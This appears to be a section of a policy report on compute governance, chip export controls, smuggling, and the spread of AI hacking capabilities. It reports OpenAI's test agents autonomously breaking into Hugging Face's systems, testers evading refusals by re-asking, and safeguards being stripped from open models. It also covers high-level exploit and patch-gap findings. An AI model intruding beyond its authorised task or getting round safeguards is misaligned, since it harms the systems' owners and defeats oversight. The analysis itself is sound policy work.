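Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips for the four American designers. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older generation of equipment. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does.

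An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. The main Chinese maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

The finished chips go into data centres. One that draws a gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud companies, and CoreWeave is the largest of the smaller ones that specialise in AI. This last step has the most firms, so an authority supervising cloud companies would have to deal with dozens of them.

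Most of these companies answer to the United States or its allies. The American government can therefore reach much more of the world's computing power than any other government, at home and through export licences. A European or Brazilian regulator has far fewer chips on its own territory and depends more on controlling access to its market.

### From concentration to enforcement

The argument that concentration makes rules enforceable goes roughly as follows. A frontier training run takes so many chips that only a few organisations have enough, and the chips draw so much power that nobody can hide the site. Records of chip sales and cloud contracts show who could do such a run, so a regulator needs to inspect only those organisations.

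Training Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would keep about 146,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual training precision, and at 40% of that speed it does 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The rest of the data centre roughly doubles the power needed for each chip, to about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need around 200 megawatts. That is as much as 160,000 American homes use.

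Outsiders can find sites of this size. Epoch AI used satellite images, the cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). If a small research institute can do this from abroad, a government with spy satellites can presumably do better. But the data centres Epoch has located so far hold only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and a satellite image can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a model or run one for customers.

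The 146,000 H100s are less than 1% of the world's stock, so there are enough chips for more than a hundred such runs at once. The number of frontier developers is limited because few companies own the chips and are willing to devote them to training, and because experiments need much more computing power than the run itself.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of it.

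Juniewicz made two estimates and combined them. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents whose diversion is alleged in court cases and investigative journalism, mostly in two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg's reporting suggested that about 50,000 chips were missing from the Malaysian sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Juniewicz then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. She assumed that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling but allowed anything from 10% to 80%, which is the main reason the final range is so wide.

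The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters can count them. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The two methods gave similar medians, 530,000 and 700,000, which is some reassurance, though they draw on a few of the same cases.

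Trade statistics also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

In theory, 660,000 H100-equivalents are enough for four simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, but they are spread over many buyers, and chips in different buildings are hard to use together. So large smuggled orders probably matter most for near-frontier models. In one case, a broker arranged 2,400 chips worth $120 million for a Chinese electrical-appliance company. The order was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, but the inspection evidently did not stop the sale. Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks.

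Renting is simpler than smuggling, and for most of this period it was generally legal. A Chinese company could use Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. In July 2026, Brand thought smuggling had increased substantially over the previous six to nine months. Lambert agreed, counting as smuggling the use of chips in Malaysia by Chinese companies working remotely from China.

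American officials spent 2026 trying to close this route. On 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are located. An 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)).

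A further rule, of 16 November, covers data centres owned by third parties. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) describes it as requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes its scope by location: it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The rule takes effect 90 days after publication, in mid-February 2027, so its effectiveness is not yet known. It governs the sale of chips, and data centres that already have them are harder to regulate.

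### Chinese chips

China can't yet make enough good chips of its own. If it could, export controls would lose most of their force. In 2026 Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much faster, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers expect Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

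Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Its leading chip of 2025 had processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch's researchers think Huawei will use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

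Developers can still train a large model on Chinese chips. In mid-2026 Meituan, the food-delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan told reporters that it had trained the model entirely on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips (The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*). The company's own description, *LongCat-2.0*, mentions only specialised AI chips and doesn't name their maker. Brand thought the claim was very likely true, and people in the field have guessed that Huawei made the chips.

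The same description gives enough detail to estimate how much computation the training run used. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters at a time, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the run took about 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the European Union's threshold. That is half of GPT-4's total and a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

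LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese chips can support training at a scale regulators care about, but it is weaker evidence about cost. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Still, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough, on paper, for six training runs the size of Grok 4's. If Beijing wanted to put that much into one model, export controls would make it expensive but would not prevent it.

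### Training over the internet

Howard imagined volunteers pooling their gaming computers to get around a limit on training compute. Slow communication makes this difficult, because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, normally after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, one exchange at 16-bit precision is 2 terabytes. Sending that much data takes seconds or less inside a data centre, but about four and a half hours over a home connection of one gigabit per second.

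DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the data that sites must exchange by letting each one train on its own for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In the original experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold. Late in 2024, Prime Intellect used a similar method and up to 112 H100s on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, several hundred times less than Meta and Google had used for their largest models.

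Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest ordinary run, and that the compute used in such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year. If that continues and frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap will shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. But growth that starts from such a small base rarely stays that fast for so long.

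A thousandth of frontier training compute is still about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b, which beats the original GPT-4. So people who train models over the internet already have enough compute to reach the frontier capabilities of 2023, though they would also need the data and skill.

However, INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied servers with eight H100s each, not gaming computers. Every site has to hold the model and its training records, which take up about 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters, or the memory of nearly 700 gaming cards. Splitting the model between homes would bring back the communication problem. The more realistic worry for a regulator is a developer who links several ordinary data centres, each too small to attract attention.

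### Small runs

The small number of chips a near-frontier model needs weakens enforcement more than any of these routes does. The table applies the same assumptions as before (H100s at 40% of top speed for 100 days) to four models. Prices are based on $2 per chip-hour, a rate at least one cloud company offered for H100s in 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rental cost |
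|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 205 MW | $700 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,100 | 8.6 MW | $29 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,700 | 2.4 MW | $8 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10^23 | 90 | 0.1 MW | $0.4 million |

The single order of 2,400 smuggled chips would have been more than enough to train Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. Even 1,700 chips are too many for a private individual, and a cloud company that rented them out would know. But thousands of universities, banks and software companies could afford them, and the site would look like any other. The training run for gpt-oss-20b would fit in a dozen servers and draw as much power as a hundred homes.

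The costs cover only the final run. A company that can produce something like Kimi K2.5 also needs chips for experiments, so it will usually have several times as many as the table suggests, along with a few hundred specialised staff. That makes it easier to find, though still harder to find than the owner of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which has more than a million H100-equivalents.

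A regulator that tracks chips can be fairly confident of knowing who is training the largest models. Its confidence falls as training runs get smaller, and is low for a model that matches a capability first reached two or three years ago.

### How well export controls have worked

Export controls come closest to testing this kind of regulation, because they try to limit who can train models by limiting who gets chips. If the aim was to stop Chinese companies from building near-frontier models, the controls have failed. Moonshot, Z.ai and others trail the frontier by months, and the lag has not clearly grown since 2023.

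Export controls have done better at limiting how much computing power China has. China's share of the world's total fell as American companies bought more chips, and the largest Huawei site that Epoch AI has examined in detail has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*), slightly more than China's total stock at the end of 2025. The shortage affects Chinese developers when they have customers to serve. Users of Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept getting errors in its first week because the company didn't have enough capacity. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

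It is uncertain how much of this is due to the controls, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States loosened the controls and exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would have more than doubled China's stock.

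The US government has permitted some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Three people told the press that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). An investigation found that two of the Chinese companies cleared to buy restricted Nvidia chips had empty offices and unknown addresses (Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

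Some of the leaks in export controls happened because a government left offshore rental of computing power legal for years and gave licences to companies it had apparently not visited. It could have decided differently, which matters because proponents of the proliferation objection tend to treat leaks as inherent to the technology.

### Running a model

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. How few depends on its size.

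Kimi K3 is about the hardest downloadable model to run. Its weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), and take up a whole server of eight Nvidia B300 chips, as Brand had expected. With the older B200, K3 needs at least 16 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. At roughly $40,000 each, the eight B300s cost about $320,000.

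Renting makes this much cheaper. The cloud company Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. At that price, a criminal group could run a private copy of one of the best open models for about $1,500 a day, with nobody reading its requests. A single large ransomware payment could pay for years of use.

Heavier use takes more hardware. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for companies that offer K3 to customers (Northflank). A fraudster running thousands of automated conversations at once would also need a cluster, or a smaller model. The same chips can serve many more copies of an efficient model. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on a frontier model, or billions based on efficient open models.

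What a regulator can learn from a hosting firm depends on what the firm sells. A firm that runs the model itself and charges for answers handles every request, so a government could require it to refuse dangerous ones, keep records and close accounts. A firm that only rents out servers knows who the customer is, how many chips they use and for how long. It usually doesn't know which model they are running, and ordinary business customers would object strongly if it looked.

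A training run that uses 10,000 chips for three months stands out in such records, whereas running K3 on 32 chips looks like thousands of other jobs. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers would help investigators after an attack and would probably deter some people, but it wouldn't reveal in advance which of those jobs was dangerous.

A regulator can't reach smaller models even through hosting firms, because a model the size of Qwen 3.5 Flash runs on a gaming card at home. The proliferation objection is therefore strongest for single users with modest needs and weakest for anyone who needs a model at industrial scale.

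### Is computing power the right thing to measure?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, further training after the main run, access to tools, and more time to reason before answering can each make a model much more capable with little extra compute. She also complained that governments had chosen their thresholds without much evidence for the particular numbers.

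As an illustration, Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the 180-billion-parameter version of Falcon released only months earlier. This comparison is a little misleading because it measures parameters rather than compute. Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model had 22 times fewer parameters but took only about five times less compute to train. A fivefold reduction in under a year is still enough to make a fixed compute threshold ineffective.

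*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (December 2024) extends the criticism from thresholds to the whole approach. It argues that existing governance relies on a "Big Compute" assumption, that capable models need large and visible infrastructure, and that smaller, open and decentralised models could make this assumption false. INTELLECT-1 and Kimi K2.5 both fit that description to some extent. The paper's proposals still cover hardware, through oversight of decentralised computing, and also include access controls and better information security.

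The defenders concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and using it as a filter costs almost nothing. Models above the threshold then get closer attention, such as tests of what they can do, and the results determine what happens next.

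Missing a dangerous model is much worse than catching a harmless one, because nobody tests the missed model, while the harmless model's developer only has to fill in some forms. Hooker's evidence is mostly about misses. Compute still predicts capability well among the largest models but poorly among smaller ones, so as a first filter it works best for finding new capabilities and worst for finding cheap copies of old ones. Longer reasoning is less of a problem for the filter's defenders than Hooker suggests, at least for heavy users, because it moves computation from the training run to the data centre that serves the model, where a regulator can still look for it.

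One possible fix is to apply the threshold to companies instead of models. A developer can keep each run below 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic did with most of its 2026 models, but it can't easily hide spending $10 billion a quarter on computing power. A threshold based on total spending would also count experiments.

A spending threshold can also miss developers of capable models. If Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, it reached roughly $7 billion in 2025. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than $700 million that year, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered Anthropic but missed both of them. In August 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at developing attack code.

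## What rules can achieve when a capability spreads within months

A rule that binds Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't cover Z.ai can't keep a model that is good at hacking away from criminals for long. Proponents of the proliferation objection conclude that such a rule achieves little. Whether they are right depends on who would cause the harm, how quickly others can defend against it, and whether anyone can undo it.

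### Accidents, misuse and state use

A model can do damage before anyone outside its developer has a copy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face's systems, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, adds that the model found previously unknown weaknesses and carried out the intrusion by itself.

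An accident like this can happen first only to the developers of the newest models, however many people can download older ones. There are few enough of these developers for an authority to set containment rules and inspect every developer. The rules would have to apply before release, though. Lawfare criticises American policy for focusing on deployment when some of the most serious risks might come from companies' internal use of their models.

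Objectors can reply that followers will build the same capability within months and may be less careful with it. Z.ai, one such follower, wrote in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". But by then followers can learn from the leaders' accidents, if rules have made the leaders report them. The regulator also has perhaps a dozen more companies to deal with, not thousands.

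In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, where an AI acts against the intent of its developer and users, a speculative risk. They would rely mainly on securing the systems an AI might attack. The July breach supports them in one respect, because Hugging Face investigated it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests, according to Axios. But the breach also makes it harder to call escapes from a laboratory speculative, even if this one was far from catastrophic.

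Misuse depends much more on how far a model spreads, because every new user is a possible attacker. TechInformed quotes British and American testers as judging Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it and gives it access to the network. The Decoder reports that its safeguards didn't hinder the testers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, testers at UK AISI simply asked again.

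Domestic rules have the least effect on foreign governments. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Booz Allen links what may be the same campaign to suspected Chinese state hackers. American or European rules on releasing software would not have taken away what the attackers already had.

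States also use closed models, however. In late 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The campaign used Anthropic's own Claude, so the company could close the accounts. A rule that requires developers to watch for misuse therefore has some effect on foreign governments as long as they find closed models worth the risk of detection.

### What a delay is worth

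The report's term for the time defenders have before a capability escapes enforceable safeguards is the preparation window. A simple model shows how much it is worth. Suppose a new closed model can exploit a certain stock of weaknesses in the world's software, and defenders with access to it fix half of the remaining weaknesses every *H* months. Attackers get an equally capable model after *L* months. The fraction of weaknesses still open by then is

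2^(−*L*/*H*)

The attackers' monthly damage starts at this fraction of what it would have been with no delay and then shrinks at the same rate, so their total damage is also reduced to this fraction.

This is the right measure for damage that people can repair or compensate, such as most fraud. For harm that nobody can undo, the chance that it happens at all matters more. Suppose that if defenders fixed nothing, one irreversible attack would succeed every 20 months on average. The expected number of successes is then

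*M* = (1/20) × (*H* / ln 2) × 2^(−*L*/*H*)

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*M*). The table compares software that defenders can fix quickly, such as web browsers, with equipment that takes years to replace.

| Defenders fix half the weaknesses every | Delay | Recoverable damage, relative to no delay | Chance of at least one irreversible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 19% |
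| 3 months | 4 months | 40% | 8% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 25% | 5% |
| 24 months | None | 100% | 82% |
| 24 months | 4 months | 89% | 79% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 84% | 77% |

Lengthening the delay from four months to six removes more than a third of the remaining recoverable damage in the fast case and about 6% in the slow one. Faster repairs help far more in the slow case. Keeping the delay at four months but fixing half the remaining weaknesses every 12 months instead of every 24 would cut the damage by 55% and lower the chance of an irreversible attack from 79% to 50%.

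The same model can test the claim that a leaky rule achieves little. Let *q* be the share of the damage that comes from attackers the rule misses, who get the capability at once. The total is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 2^(−*L*/*H*)

of what it would have been. If *q* is 10%, *L* is six months and *H* is three, about a third of the damage remains, compared with a quarter under a perfect rule. A leak of that size is hardly a reason to give up on the rule. But *q* measures damage, not people. If the few attackers beyond the law are the most dangerous ones, *q* could be most of the total.

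The model assumes that defenders start work on the first day, which favors the case for delay. If they wait until the attacks begin, the delay postpones the damage without reducing it. The model also covers only one capability, whereas each new frontier AI model may reveal another set of weaknesses before defenders have dealt with the previous set.

### Permanent non-proliferation or a window for adaptation

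Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 strategy paper for keeping models capable of catastrophic misuse away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This line of thought, as Toner summarises it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is that enough people want to commit mass murder that some will try it with AI, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. On this view, governments should track advanced chips, developers should secure the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards should stop the models from helping attackers.

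Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the argument's premises but rejects its conclusion. She argues that rules against misuse have to target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and not just the most advanced models. As that capability gets cheaper, she says, the rules must cover more people every year.

She illustrates this with an imaginary world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

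A popular form of the objection cites nuclear weapons, whose history supports the opposite conclusion. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty didn't stop their spread and won't rein in AI. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, almost sixty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so the treaty is a poor example of a rule that achieved nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan make a better version of the argument in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no similar physical bottleneck.

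Hendrycks and his co-authors could best reply that some defences are slow. In the slow case above, a delay must last two years to halve the damage, and no recent lag comes close. For biological weapons, a few months' delay might accomplish almost nothing, because a vaccine or a new ventilation system takes years. Publication is also something of a bottleneck, since only a handful of companies have lately published weights near the frontier. If they all withheld one class of dangerous capability, amateurs would have to wait until a less scrupulous group could afford to train such a model.

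That could take years, but a single theft or defection would end it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. Toner instead proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Power grid operators could rework their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive tools before attackers have anything as good. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals.

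Toner welcomes the delay that comes from keeping frontier models private for months or years before comparable open ones appear. She would also give defenders more time by warning them earlier, through better forecasts and through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Defenders can begin preparing as soon as they know a capability is coming, which may be well before any company sells it.

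This plan needs time that rapid progress may not allow. Toner admits that the window could be too short or the defences too hard to build, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training the base model of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

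Toner answers that adaptation is still a better use of effort than trying to close off access indefinitely. The worked example supports her where defenders can speed up, but not for harms that nobody knows how to defend against. She also says explicitly that her argument does not cover AI systems escaping human control.

Some of the people who wrote the 2023 proposals have moved in the same direction. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Lennart Heim, who defended compute thresholds, also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It proposes adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level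 of spread.

### Resilience and its own leaks

Narayanan and Kapoor would shift more effort away from models than Toner would. Their first argument for resilience is that models lack context about how their output will be used. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or phishing, so a safeguard inside the model will block too much or too little. Mail filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

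Kapoor and Narayanan also think defenders have often gained more from dangerous tools than attackers have. Programs called fuzzers, which bombard software with unusual inputs to find flaws, have outperformed humans for years and are free to download. Software makers adopted them, fixed what they found and ended up with safer products. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline.

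The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that this experience carries over to AI. He thinks society can't build the right defences in advance, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary government action. In their response to his essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that general defences don't depend on predicting the attack. For example, a hospital with tested backups can recover from ransomware whether a person or a model wrote it.

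The reply works better for hospitals than for pandemics. A version of the objection's last premise also applies to resilience, because a defence that misses some targets leaves them open to attack. The essay says that schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies are at real risk, and that the US government has a poor record of the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires. An attacker needs only one unprepared hospital. But each hospital that prepares is safer, so partial resilience is worth having for the same reason that a partial rule is.

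In practice, Kapoor and Narayanan differ little from Toner. They say non-proliferation can gain a few months at most, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They disagree with the other camps about open models. They would cautiously promote open releases to spread power and make good defensive tools available, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

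### Rules for publishers, hosts and users

Lawmakers can also regulate what people do with a finished model instead of how it is trained. Rules for users, such as criminal penalties and liability, suit harms that courts can remedy and offenders they can reach. These rules do little about an irreversible attack or an attacker in a country that won't extradite.

The phishing example also weakens the case for relying on the companies that host models, though a host can see what the model can't, such as one account requesting ten thousand emails that impersonate the same bank. The stronger objection is that serious criminals can rent their own servers, so rules for hosts would stop mostly careless attackers and attackers with little money. That may be most of the people who commit fraud, but stopping only these attackers is much less reassuring when the threat is terrorism.

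Rules on publishing weights apply at the last moment when anyone can still control the model. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. xAI and Google can repair those safeguards. With an open model, however, users can strip out the safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted of GLM-5.2. Mistral has released a separate program, Shieldstral, that screens text and images, but an attacker can leave it switched off.

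Opponents of publication rules argue that the rules would hurt defenders too. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, although another person quoted by The Next Web thinks he overstates this. Defenders do benefit from open models that they can run privately and no company can switch off. The argument is weaker if the rule only delays publication while defenders use the model under supervision, as Z.ai arranged voluntarily.

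### Mythos Preview and the open models that followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure important software. Because the company expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", it did not promise to contain them, and limited the release to allow time to prepare.

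Firefox is the clearest example of how defenders used it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes flaws that the browser's developers found with the model's help. One is triggered when a web page adds more than 65,535 rows to a table, which overflows a 16-bit number that Firefox uses for layout. Fuzzing had failed to find it for years. Other flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain malicious pages. Fuzzing is bad at finding these, and the developers thought AI analysis covered them much more thoroughly.

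Reports that an open model had matched Mythos began to appear in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. UK AISI, which tests a wider range of skills, placed GLM-5.2 level with models from before Mythos. Both may be right, because finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at that second step, less than five months after the April announcement. The gap was still large for long attacks. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated corporate attack The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Kimi K3 later completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

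In early autumn Nathan Lambert argued that the fears had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

We would expect a quiet September if the restricted release had worked, but also if the danger had never been great. When GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had already spent months fixing software with Mythos Preview. A leak in April would have given them no such time. If they fixed half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, about a third of the original ones would have been left by the end of August.

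A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, then followed in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written by the end of the month, Lambert (2026) was less comfortable with the word "fine". He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he expected a costly change in how the industry handles software. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

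The October surge in published flaws does not prove either side right. Defenders often find such flaws before attackers do, so the surge reflects repairs as well as danger. It is also unclear how many attackers used open models, closed models or none. If most of the damage came from downloaded models, that would support both the objectors' doubts about rules for closed models and the argument that the time gained by delay was badly needed.

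An experiment at Epoch AI showed that security fixes can help attackers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes, and it worked backwards from them to build attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. According to Lambert, a user only had to visit a malicious page for the attacker to be able to copy files from the computer, though a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

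Defenders should therefore use a preparation window to get fixes to users faster, as well as to find and fix flaws faster, because attackers can read a fix weeks before it reaches users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Firefox has over 200 million users. Most of them get updates automatically, but the owner of an old factory controller may never install one, and each fix the manufacturer publishes then makes that machine easier to attack.

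### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai faced a smaller version of Anthropic's choice in August. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The company wrote on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, and it offered free scans to open-source maintainers.

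A two-week delay reduces damage by about 10% if defenders fix half the weaknesses every three months, and by just over 1% if fixing half takes them two years. These benefits are small, but so was the burden on Z.ai. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had been prepared to cancel publication after a bad result, but there is no sign of what result would have led it to do so. Z.ai acknowledged on X that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used them. The model has since had about 410,000 downloads in a month, according to its Hugging Face page.

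OpenAI and Anthropic instead chose lasting restrictions, requiring organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in response to the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so he had an interest in saying so. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

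The episode is evidence against the idea that Chinese developers will always publish immediately, regardless of the danger. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a binding rule, because a voluntary two-week pause hardly affects a company's market position, while a six-month pause would deprive it of most of the value of an open release.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June

The American government has used its power mainly on closed models. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

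Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal process of making rules. The withdrawal scores high on the first two tests and arguably on the third. They consider testing before release, the other half of American policy that month, fairly mild. Lawfare accepts that some government review will probably be necessary but calls the existing review "an arbitrary process with unknown standards" and doubts that it will make anyone reliably safer.

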